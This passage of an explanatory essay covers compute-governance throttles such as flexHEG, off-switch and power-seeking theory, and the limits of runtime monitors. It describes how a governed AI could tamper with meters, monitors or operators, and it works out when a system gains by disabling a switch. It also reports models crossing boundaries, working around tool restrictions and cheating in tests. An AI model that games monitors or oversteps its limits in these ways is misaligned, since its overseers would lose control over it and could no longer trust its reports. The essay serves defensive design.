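# Protecting compliance throttles from the AI systems they limit

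## What a compliance throttle is and who might tamper with it

A compliance throttle is a mechanism that cuts, slows or withholds an AI system's computing power or access unless a monitor finds that the system is following its rules. Most of the relevant designs come from compute governance, the branch of AI policy that regulates AI through the chips it runs on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains why chips suit this purpose: large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them; governments can restrict who buys the chips; and computing operations can be counted. The designs have names such as offline licensing, off-switches and hardware-enabled guarantees, and their designers mostly had regulators and treaties in mind.

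Some proposals describe a throttle without calling it one. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a regulator or treaty body gives each chip a budget of floating-point operations (FLOPs, the basic arithmetic steps of AI work). The chip counts the operations it performs, and once it has used up the budget it shuts down or slows severely until a new licence arrives. The amount of computation triggers this limit. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest a full compliance throttle, in which a chip's next licence could depend on auditors having received evidence that its recent use met the rules.

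Any such throttle has four parts. The meter supplies measurements, for example from an operation counter or a power sensor. The monitor compares those measurements with the rules. The actuator carries out the limit by slowing, pausing or resetting a chip. The fourth part is evidence for an outside overseer, such as a regulator or an auditor, who otherwise could not tell whether the other parts had worked. Tampering with any one part can undermine the throttle. If the meter undercounts, even a sound monitor will approve a run it should have stopped. If somebody has disconnected the actuator, the monitor's correct decision has no effect. Forged evidence instead hides such failures from the overseer.

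### flexHEG, and one request for compute

The most fully described public proposal is flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. David "davidad" Dalrymple developed the original concept, and ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned a three-part report on it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a device with two components besides the AI chip. One is a small, auditable guarantee processor that sits between the AI chip and the outside world and checks the chip's work against rules. The other is a secure enclosure around both chips, which erases secret keys when it detects tampering and can also permanently disable the AI chip.

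Petrie and Aarne give an example that shows how all four parts work together. Suppose a rule limits each training run to 10²⁶ FLOPs, and a governed system (the AI system whose compute the throttle limits) submits a job that will run on thousands of chips. Before the job starts, each chip is power-cycled to clear leftover data, and the guarantee processor opens a new session with its count at zero. The job's instructions and data can then reach the chip only through an "interlock", a component on the chip's data path.

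The interlock does the metering by logging the operations its own chip has performed, using the chip's built-in performance counters, the code the chip runs or its power use. Since the job spans many chips, each batch of data leaving a chip begins with that chip's whole log. The receiving interlock adds any sources missing from its own log and, for each source already listed, keeps the higher of the two counts.

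Keeping a separate count for every source prevents the double counting that would soon occur with a single running total. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back labelled 3,000. With a single total, the first chip would add that 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, when the true figure is 3,000. A log of separate counts covering a million chips takes up only roughly 30 megabytes.

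Data from outside the cluster might come from earlier computation that nobody counted, so the log records how much came in and its hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can recompute from the data and that changes if the data changes. An auditor who has inspected the data can vouch for the hash. If no auditor has done so, the design can impose a delay. Petrie and Aarne estimate that with a three-month delay, somebody chaining capped runs together would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOPs.

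The guarantee processor, acting as the monitor, adds up the log and compares the sum with the limit of 10²⁶. If the sum reaches the limit, the device acts as the actuator and halts the work. Results leave the cluster with a certificate that carries a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The certificate lets a regulator learn that the run stayed within the rule without seeing the model. The weakest step is the first, in which the interlock counts its own chip's operations. Petrie and Aarne assume that this count can be accurate, and the rest of the scheme depends on that assumption.

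The four parts can be in different places. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design with thousands of tiny security blocks spread across the AI chip. Each block starts with an allowance of zero, sends out a random number used only once, and waits for a signed licence that matches that number. A valid licence adds to the allowance, and each operation the block authorises reduces it by one. When the allowance is zero, the block stops the circuitry it controls. The meter and actuator are both on the chip, but whoever signs the licences judges compliance elsewhere. Petrie leaves open how that party should decide.

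FlexHEG is a design, and no complete device has been made public. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), predicted that a concerted effort could produce compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. Public work so far is piecemeal. Petrie and Aarne mention one prototype, a meter that takes high-resolution power measurements. A team listed in the PL Network directory reports demonstrating prototypes of policy-enforcing hardware at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere. A talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) covered developing and testing a self-destruct response for graphics chips. The company TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware, and jonathan h advertised jobs there that included prototyping.

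More recent assessments are cautious. Ansari rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning it is plausible but has no working prototypes, although this rating relies on an earlier judgement by other researchers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) still lists on-chip monitors and tamper-proof enclosures among proposed solutions. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay from the think tank IFP, calls for about $30 million over three years to reach a mature prototype. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be.

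### Layers of control

How much damage a piece of software can do depends largely on its privilege level, which the processor enforces. An ordinary program runs at the lowest level and can use only the memory and devices that the kernel, the core of the operating system, has granted it. The kernel can normally inspect or stop any ordinary program. Cloud companies usually run a hypervisor beneath the kernel, which divides one physical machine into several virtual ones and controls each of them. Whoever controls the kernel can therefore tamper with a monitor that runs as an ordinary program, and moving the monitor into the kernel helps only if no attacker controls the hypervisor.

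Firmware is the low-level code that runs a device, such as the AI chip, the network card or the module that manages the server. Petrie and Aarne consider it harder to subvert than ordinary software because many devices will run only firmware that carries the manufacturer's digital signature. They add that physical attacks have defeated these signature checks on devices without the right protections.

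In security engineering, the trusted computing base is everything that must behave correctly for a guarantee to hold. It includes hardware, software and people, such as the employees who guard the signing keys. A smaller base is better because it is easier for outsiders to inspect. This is a large part of the case for a separate guarantee processor, whose makers could publish its design without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets.

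If the firmware checks the operating system, something has to check the firmware. These checks end at a component that nothing else checks, called the root of trust. In Petrie's off-switch, public keys that the manufacturer wires permanently into the circuit fill much of that role. Nobody can swap them later by changing a setting, and an attacker who reads them gains nothing, because the private keys are kept elsewhere.

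### The possible adversaries

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from a Washington think tank, follows security convention in using "adversary" for anyone who tries to get round a mechanism, including an ordinary company that wants to evade a regulation. A compliance throttle has three potential adversaries, which differ mostly in what they can access.

The chip's owner or operator has the most access. Operators typically control the kernel and the hypervisor, decide which machine a job runs on, and can open the rack. CNAS warns that firms do not typically design the commercial versions of these security features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. Petrie and Aarne add that if the owner is a state, it may also have influenced the design or manufacture of the devices meant to constrain it.

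An outside attacker starts with none of this and must get in over the network, through a stolen chip or with an insider's help. Such attackers can still be formidable. The main threat Petrie considers is a clandestine project outside any government, with about a billion dollars and real hardware expertise. An attacker's aim matters as much as its budget. Stealing a model may require breaking only one device, while escaping a licensing scheme may require modifying thousands or millions.

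The governed system might also tamper with the throttle. It already runs code on the AI chips and, if its developers use it as an agent, on the ordinary processors beside them, with whatever permissions they have given it. The meter measures the system's own activity. The system can also write to people, including the operators and auditors on whom the throttle depends, and try to persuade them. It cannot open an enclosure or move a cable unless a person does that for it, so the worst case is probably an alliance in which an operator gives it physical access, either because the operator shares its aims or because it has persuaded them to help.

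The hardware literature largely omits this third adversary, the AI system itself. Petrie and colleagues name loss of control over AI among the risks that flexHEG might reduce, but the threat scenarios in Petrie and Aarne feature only developers, states, outside thieves and rogue employees. Ansari's three tiers of adversary (commercial, non-state and nation-state) are all human organisations. The analysis of physical attacks in these works applies fairly well to a throttle, since such attacks require people anyway. Their confident claims about software are harder to apply, because the works did not assess software against an adversary that runs on the machine all day.

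### Covert and overt

Petrie and Aarne also distinguish adversaries by whether they mind getting caught. A covert adversary acts only if it expects to escape detection, while an overt one does not care. They treat a company under domestic regulation as covert. They expect the risk of whistleblowers to keep the number of conspirators small, though they point out that dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in the scheme that let its cars pass emissions tests. They also expect random inspections to limit physical tampering to a few devices that the company could plausibly report as lost. A state that secretly cheats on a treaty might assign hundreds of specialists to the job, and one that openly repudiates the treaty might assign thousands.

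Covert and overt adversaries call for different hardware. A tamper-evident enclosure, which leaves a trace of interference for an inspector to find, may be enough against a covert adversary. It does little against an overt adversary, who no longer cares whether inspectors find out. That adversary calls for a tamper-responsive enclosure, which detects the attack and disables the chip before the attacker can bypass the rules.

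A governed system doesn't fit neatly into either class. It has reason to behave like a covert adversary as long as people would shut it down or retrain it if they discovered its tampering. But if one success would put it out of their reach, the prospect of later discovery would not deter it, and it is effectively an overt adversary.

Petrie and Aarne sort the possible attacks into six kinds:

- exploiting flaws in firmware
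- exploiting badly specified rules, so that the monitor misclassifies a workload
- tampering physically with the parts that enforce the limit
- using backdoors that somebody inserted during design or manufacture
- secretly changing how a cluster is connected
- attacking the infrastructure that authorises devices, for example by stealing its keys

Anything that can run code, including the governed system, can exploit firmware flaws and badly specified rules. Stealing keys requires network access or a cooperative employee, so an attacker could also get them through persuasion. Physical tampering and adding hardware to a cluster generally require someone to handle the equipment. Inserting a backdoor requires a role in the design process, long before the chip is switched on. An AI system could have that role if engineers use it to write firmware or lay out circuits.

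Petrie and Aarne require only that the drawbacks of circumvention outweigh the benefits for most actors, not that security against these threats be perfect. That is reasonable for companies and states, which would have to spend money, commit staff and risk exposure. It is much less clear how to weigh the drawbacks and benefits for an AI system.

### Protection that points the wrong way

Most trusted hardware is designed to protect a workload from its host, whereas a throttle must protect the monitor from the workload. A hospital that rents a cloud server, for example, can use a secure enclave (a part of a processor or a virtual machine that hardware isolates from other software) to keep its records from whoever runs the server. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes protection that holds even when an attacker controls the operating system, and KU Leuven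 describes the aim as shielding data even from the cloud provider. With a throttle, the workload and the operator may both be adversaries, and the monitor has to keep working while the workload runs nearby and supplies much of what the monitor reads. Isolation also imposes no limits by itself. Petrie and Aarne note that an enclave makes the record of a computation hard to falsify but does not stop a developer from running different software with no rules built in.

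## Why a throttled system may have a reason to interfere

Unlike an ordinary program, an AI system that pursues goals might have a reason to stop a monitor from slowing it down. A throttle withholds computing power, and such a system can usually get more done with more of it. This argument is older than the throttle designs, and most of the theory behind it concerns the off switch, a cruder device.

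### Compute as a means to other ends

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies drives because he expected them to appear "unless explicitly counteracted". They don't depend on a survival instinct. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *The Off-Switch Game*, in which a robot can't fetch the coffee once somebody has switched it off. Even a robot indifferent to its own existence therefore has a reason to stay on.

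Compute is about as general a resource as software can have. With more of it, a system can consider more options, check its work or run more copies of itself. A throttled system could try to get more compute or make better use of what it has. Both responses are on Omohundro's list, but only the first endangers the throttle.

Alexander Turner and colleagues turned the general idea into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), and Turner developed them in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Their setting is a Markov decision process, a simple model in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. A discount rate γ makes later rewards count for less. The power of a state s is roughly how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible reward functions R:

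POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the total discounted reward under the best possible policy. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, and the factor in front keeps the value finite as γ approaches 1. Turner proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. Many environments in which an agent can be shut down have these symmetries.

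Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four states. In 18 of them, or three quarters, the highest reward is in a state the agent can reach only by staying on. The agent then has a reason to avoid shutdown, even though none of the assignments rewards survival itself.

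One objection is that counting reward functions doesn't predict which goals a system will have, because developers don't draw goals at random and training might well produce one that is compatible with shutdown. The original theorems also concern optimal policies, which real systems do not have, although Turner's thesis extends the theory to learned ones. Keeping options open is also much milder than seizing control. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that Turner's result does not justify what it calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", the stronger claim that AI systems would pursue their goals to catastrophic ends.

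These objections have less force against the weaker claim that matters for a throttle, which is that extra compute can't hurt an agent that cares only about results. This is true without any theorem, because the agent can always leave the extra compute idle. But it doesn't show that the extra compute is worth tampering for, since tampering may fail or may provoke a response, and the theorems don't measure either risk.

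### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when a machine would let a human switch it off. In their game, a robot has a plan whose value to a human is U. The human knows U, while the robot has only beliefs about it. The robot moves first. It can bypass the human and carry out the plan, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce the plan and wait, in which case the human either allows it (U) or switches the robot off (0).

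The robot aims to benefit the human, so it compares these choices by their expected value to her. If she is rational, she allows the plan when U is positive and blocks it when U is negative. Deferring to her is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], where E means the average over the robot's beliefs. A robot that acts without her has to decide using only the average of U, so its choice is worth max(E[U], 0).

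Suppose the robot thinks U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting alone is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the plan exactly when it would do harm. The off switch is worth 6 − 2 = 4 to the robot, so the robot has good reason to keep it working.

The first theorem in *The Off-Switch Game* generalises this. If the human is rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether U is positive or negative. This holds for the same reason that free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off.

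Now suppose the robot is certain that U = +10, and the human wrongly blocks the plan one time in ten. Deferring is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and acting alone is worth 10, so the robot does better by disabling the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring is optimal for a robot certain about U only if the human is rational.

A threshold separates these two cases. Suppose the stakes are still plus or minus 10, the robot's probability that the plan is good is p (at least one half), and the human errs at rate e in both directions. Deferring is then worth 10(p − e) and acting alone is worth 10(2p − 1), so the robot should defer as long as e is less than 1 − p, which means the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot. If the human errs one time in ten, the robot stops deferring once it is more than 90% sure the plan is good.

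For beliefs that follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the advantage of deferring over the best alternative:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

The function π(U) is the probability that the human allows a plan worth U, and π′ is its slope, which is steep if her decisions closely track the plan's value. C is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to defer when it is less certain of the plan's value or when her judgement is better, but it loses more from each override when it expects a large benefit. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

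Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence justifies produces less value, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. They also point out that in their model the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself.

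The result depends most on the assumption that the robot already aims to benefit the human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which restates the problem as a game of incomplete information, keeps this assumption. If the robot has some unrelated goal, the result no longer holds, because the human's choice carries no information about that goal. Deferring then yields a mixture of the plan's value and zero, which can't exceed the better of the two.

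### From an off switch to a throttle

In a throttle, a monitor replaces the human and applies a rule instead of judging the plan as she did. This weakens even a well-meaning system's reason to defer. Under the earlier rule that limits each training run to 10²⁶ operations, for example, the monitor halts a run at the limit whether the run is useful or dangerous. If the monitor's decisions are independent of U, the slope π′ is zero and Δ cannot be positive. The system then has a reason to defer only if it treats the rule itself as evidence, for instance because the regulator who wrote it knew of risks that the system can't see.

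A throttle may also slow a system without stopping it, so less is at stake on both sides. If the throttle halves the value of whatever it acts on, the two worked examples change as follows.

| The system's belief about U | Monitor's errors | Defer to an off switch | Defer to a half-speed throttle | Act alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 (60%) or −10 (40%) | none | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| +10 for certain | one wrong block in ten | 9 | 9.5 | 10 |

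The uncertain system gains only 2 from the throttle, compared with 4 from the off switch, because a harmful plan at half speed still does half the harm. The overconfident system loses 0.5 by accepting the throttle, compared with the 1 it would lose by accepting an off switch. A gentler limit therefore reduces resistance and protection by the same proportion.

The off-switch game is also played only once, while a throttle acts repeatedly. Suppose the overconfident system expects 100 such jobs. It would get 950 by accepting the half-speed throttle and 1,000 by disabling it undetected at the start. If discovery leads to immediate and permanent shutdown, tampering is worthwhile only when the chance of discovery is below 5%. With a full off switch instead of the throttle, the system would accept up to a 10% chance of discovery. These figures assume that the system loses everything if it is discovered,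 which is false of a system that expects to be out of reach by then.

The most helpful difference between a throttle and an off switch is that a throttle is conditional. A human can press an off switch for any reason, but a system under a compliance throttle can normally keep its compute by following the rules. It has a reason to interfere only if complying would be worse for it than interfering, or if the monitor makes so many mistakes that compliance doesn't protect it. Undemanding rules and an accurate monitor therefore help protect the throttle.

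### Designs that remove the incentive

Several researchers have tried to build agents that have no reason to resist. Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference in 2010, and Nate Soares, Armstrong and colleagues analysed it in *Corrigibility* (2015). The designer adds a correction to the agent's objective so that it expects the same score whether or not somebody switches it off. If normal operation is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 0, the correction adds 10 to the agent's score upon shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this as a generic way to alter a given objective that, at best, makes the agent indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

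Indifference is fragile because an agent with no reason to break the switch has no reason to preserve it, so a trivial convenience could lead the agent to break it. For a throttle, the correction would also have to match the value of the lost compute at every level of slowdown, and nobody knows that value precisely. A fully compensated system would lose nothing by breaking the rules, so the throttle would still limit damage but would no longer encourage compliance.

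In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong study a different problem, how interruptions affect what an agent learns. They treat an interruption as temporarily forcing the agent to follow another policy. Some learning methods, called off-policy, can estimate the value of the best course of action from data in which the agent did something else. Orseau and Armstrong prove that with such methods, and with some constraints on how often interruptions occur, the agent learns the same optimal policy as if nobody had interrupted it. That policy might still include tampering, if tampering increases the agent's reward for other reasons. The result also applies imperfectly to a throttle, because a slowdown changes how much the agent can achieve as well as what it does, and the agent can learn from that loss.

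*Agent Incentives: A Causal Perspective* (Everitt et al., 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, graphs whose arrows run from an agent's decisions through events in the world to its objective. It proves that, for a single decision, a diagram permits an incentive to control a variable if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the objective. With a throttle, the system's behaviour affects the monitor's verdict, the verdict affects how much compute the system gets, and the compute affects how well it does its task. This path makes the incentive possible, but whether a particular system has it depends on the probabilities and rewards involved. Designers can't remove the arrow from behaviour to verdict, since the monitor exists to respond to behaviour. They could try to remove the arrow from compute to objective by scoring the system as if it had received a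 fixed amount of compute, but this raises the difficulties of indifference again.

An earlier paper by Everitt and others, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), distinguishes tampering with a reward function from tampering with its inputs. An agent that rates future outcomes by its present reward function gains nothing by rewriting that function to get higher scores. It could still feed the function false inputs, which is closer to the problem a throttle's designer faces.

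In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Elliott Thornley proved three theorems showing that agents satisfying some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up. By the same logic, a system with long-term projects would probably resist a throttle more than one that cares only about its current task.

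Thornley's own proposal is to give agents incomplete preferences. The agent would prefer some outcomes to others when it runs for the same length of time in each, but would have no preference between outcomes of different lengths. This differs from indifference. Somebody who is indifferent between tea and coffee will choose the coffee if it comes with a biscuit, but somebody who can't rank two careers may still be unable to after one employer adds a small bonus. An agent that can't rank a short run against a long one would similarly not change its shutdown time for a small inducement. Thornley and others have trained agents in small simulated grids to behave roughly this way.

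To apply the idea to a throttle, a designer would replace running time with compute, so that the system worked well at any given level of compute and had no preference between levels. The theorems would need new proofs. Such a system would also be harder to train, since a useful system often has to decide how much compute a task needs, and that decision looks much like a preference between levels.

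### Avoidance without a plan

This theory concerns agents that choose actions for their outcomes. Training can produce behaviour that avoids a throttle without any such choice. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good results, which makes whatever it did beforehand more likely. Suppose two methods do a job equally well, but one triggers the throttle in a fifth of training runs, and a throttled run earns half the usual reward. On average, that method earns 90% as much as the other, so training gradually favours the one that doesn't trigger the throttle.

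The favoured behaviour might trigger the throttle less because it follows the rules, or because it breaks them in ways the monitor misses. The reward is the same in both cases. A model can learn to break rules undetected without representing the monitor or planning to deceive it. Replacing the monitor may well defeat such a habit, but a system that plans can adapt to the new one. Developers can reduce the pressure by leaving the throttle's effects out of the training reward and by using evidence from outside the monitor to check compliance.

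There is some evidence that such habits can spread. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes an August 2026 study by the AI company Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

### How current models treat restrictions

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic concluded that the models tended to discount evidence that their surroundings were real and continued the task even when this could cause harm. It found no concealment, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt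 to evade oversight.

Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity, but it had studied only three of the four incidents in depth. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that the assessment leaves out, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the live internet during testing by the UK AI Security Institute.

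The investigation shows how hard it is to infer motives from behaviour. In July, Anthropic accepted the models' statements that they believed they were in a simulation, but by September it regretted making such strong claims based on what the models said. One research model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real. This looks like restraint, but the model continued in most of the runs when Anthropic re-ran the episode from various points. Anthropic also found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the most serious incident because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing real was at stake. A throttle could fail in the same way if its monitor relies on the governed system's account of its own actions, even if the system does not intend to deceive.

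A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, some on US government websites. The cases included the model working around restrictions on data and on one of its own tools. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

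UK AISI, the same British institute, has measured how often models cheat on tasks without being prompted to. It counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. In its July 2026 tests of five OpenAI and Anthropic models, the share of runs with attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% to 14.1%, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). The institute treats these figures as lower bounds because its automated checker can miss cases, and it cautions that cheating does not imply a humanlike intent to deceive.

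The range is much wider in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its cheating test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test counts as cheating tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using. Training probably explains much of this disregard for restrictions, which can't simply be a product of high capability when models differ this much.

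None of this shows that models have a drive to keep compute. In the incidents and tests above, the restrictions hindered a model's task, and a model that pursues its task too hard would behave the same way. Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for a different case, in which a model pursues a motivation of its own against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model. To test for a drive to keep compute, researchers would have to give a model a task it could comfortably finish within a limit and see whether it still interfered with the limit.

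Test results may not carry over to ordinary use either. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose changed the results substantially, for better or worse depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. Some apparent disregard for rules may therefore come from a model's wrong guess about what the testers want.

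The absence of a drive to keep compute is only partly reassuring, though. A throttle that takes effect halfway through a job restricts a model in the middle of its task, and some current models often work around such restrictions.

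## What a runtime monitor can enforce and what it can measure

Even a tamper-proof monitor cannot enforce some rules by watching a system and stopping it, and the rules it can enforce in theory still require accurate measurements in practice. The theory goes back to the 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer.

### The reference monitor

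Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, addressed a threat that closely resembles a governed system: a legitimate user who writes programs in order to take control of the machine that runs them. Guards and locked doors do nothing about somebody who is already using the computer. The study recommended a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks each attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what it may use. Anderson set three requirements:

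- The monitor must check every attempt, without exception.
- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

For a throttle, checking every attempt means that no chip can do unmetered work. Anderson adds that any program exempt from the checks becomes part of the security mechanism, so it must also be tamper-proof and small. For example, if a maintenance mode pauses the meter, the firmware that controls this mode needs as much protection as the monitor. The stored count, the rules and the actuator must also be tamper-proof, since changing any of them changes the outcome.

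Monitors built on AI are too large to test completely. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a language model could review a chip's logs for signs of a disguised workload. It might notice things that simple rules miss, but it has far too many parameters and possible inputs to test them all. The guarantee processor is easier to test, provided that its rules stay simple.

Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer with the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but suspended this check for most of the operating system, even when the operating system was acting for that user. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor didn't help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse and test teams had repeatedly broken in. Anderson also put little weight on failed break-in attempts,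 because they leave the system's security unknown. This is a particular worry when the eventual attacker may be more capable than the testers.

### Rules that stopping can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches one run of a program and can only stop it. Such a monitor has a record of the run so far. It has no information about what the program will do next or what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider shows that an enforceable rule must therefore meet three conditions:

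1. The rule judges each run on its own, without comparing it with other runs.
2. If a finite run σ breaks the rule, every continuation of σ also breaks it.
3. If an endless run breaks the rule, some finite opening stretch of it already does.

Computer scientists call such rules safety properties, a technical term for rules of the form "this bad thing never happens".

A compute budget qualifies. If step k uses c_k operations and the budget is B, the rule is

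c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B for every n.

The total number of operations depends only on the run being monitored. It never falls, because no step uses a negative number of operations, so later behaviour can't repair a breach. Any breach happens at a definite step, and the monitor needs to store only the total so far. With a budget of 100 operations and a total of 97, it allows a step that uses 3 and stops the run before a step that uses 4.

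The monitor needs a figure for how much of the budget each step will use, or an upper bound on it, before the step happens. A meter that reports once a second lets the total overshoot the limit by up to a second's work, so the designer has to set the limit lower by that amount. The choice of actuator also affects which limits the monitor can enforce. Slowing a chip can enforce a limit on operations per second but not a total budget, because a slowed run still reaches the same total eventually.

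A monitor can't enforce a rule that only requires something to happen eventually. If a developer must eventually give every new model a safety test, the test could still happen tomorrow no matter how long the developer has put it off, so the monitor never has grounds to stop the run. Schneider's example is a shop that has taken a customer's money. A monitor can prevent the shop from doing anything else until it delivers, but can't make it deliver. A throttle could likewise enforce a stricter rule, allowing the developer at most N further operations before the test, but couldn't make the test happen.

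The same difficulty arises if a regulator may approve a budget breach afterwards. Later approval would make the run compliant, so the monitor can't determine at the time of the breach whether to stop it. Requiring approval in advance solves this.

A runtime monitor can't enforce rules about information flow because they depend on runs that never took place. For example, if a system that must keep a secret answers "yes" to a question, the answer leaks information if the system would have said "no" had the secret been different, and one run can't show that. A monitor can enforce a cruder rule, such as allowing no messages after the system has read the secret file, but this blocks harmless messages too.

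Schneider's result also implies that monitors can be combined. If one enforces a budget and another restricts network connections, together they enforce both rules, and stopping extra runs never breaks a safety property. This suggests that a language model could be used despite its size, provided it can only add restrictions and never lift the ones that a small, well-tested program enforces. An error by the model could then stop legitimate work but couldn't raise the limit.

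### Actions a monitor can hold back, and events it cannot prevent

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress a program's actions or insert new ones. It can hold actions back while the program continues as if they had happened, then release them once the whole sequence is known to be valid, much as databases handle transactions.

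Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce a larger class of rules, which they call infinite renewal properties. Under such a rule, an endless run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its finite opening stretches are valid. One example is a rule that an audit must eventually follow every export of a model. A monitor that can only stop the run can't enforce this rule, because the audit has never happened yet right after an export. An edit automaton can hold the export back and release both actions in order only after the audit takes place.

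This works only for actions that can wait. A monitor can't simulate sending an email if the program needs the reply, as Ligatti and colleagues point out, and it can't insert an action that requires a secret key it lacks. Computation can't wait either, because the program needs the result to continue. A throttle can therefore keep a finished model inside the cluster, but it can't undo the operations that produced it.

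*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the ticking of a clock. It compares a rule that forbids logging in for three time units after a failure with one that requires a delivery within three time units of each request. Both are safety properties, but only the login rule is enforceable, because the monitor can block a login until enough time has passed but can't stop time from running out on a delivery.

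Whether a monitor can enforce a throttle's rule therefore depends on how the rule is worded. A monitor cannot enforce "The system must report every hour," because it can neither produce a report nor delay the end of the hour. It can enforce "The system may not compute for more than an hour after its last report," because it can stop the computation. The monitor can at best observe what the governed system does on computers outside the throttle's control.

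Basin and colleagues also asked whether an algorithm can determine if a rule is enforceable. An algorithm can do this for rules written as finite-state machines, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so checking large rules may be impractical. They prove that no algorithm can determine enforceability in every case for a more expressive class of rules, which requires a memory stack.

Recent work applies this theory to AI agents. *VIGIL* (2026) and *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describe reference monitors that check an agent's actions as it works. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves that a gate that must allow or block each action before it takes effect can enforce only safety properties. For instance, it can cap an agent's total daily payments to each recipient, but it can't ensure that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. The gate can't retract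 a payment, and blocking one might disrupt an agent that was about to confirm it.

### What flexHEG could measure

These theorems assume that the monitor receives a true and complete record of the run. That is fairly easy to arrange for files, because a program has to request access through the operating system, and the monitor checks that request. But a throttle's monitor has to infer the amount of computation from signals the chip gives off. Petrie and Aarne list five sources of such signals for flexHEG, each requiring trust in something different.

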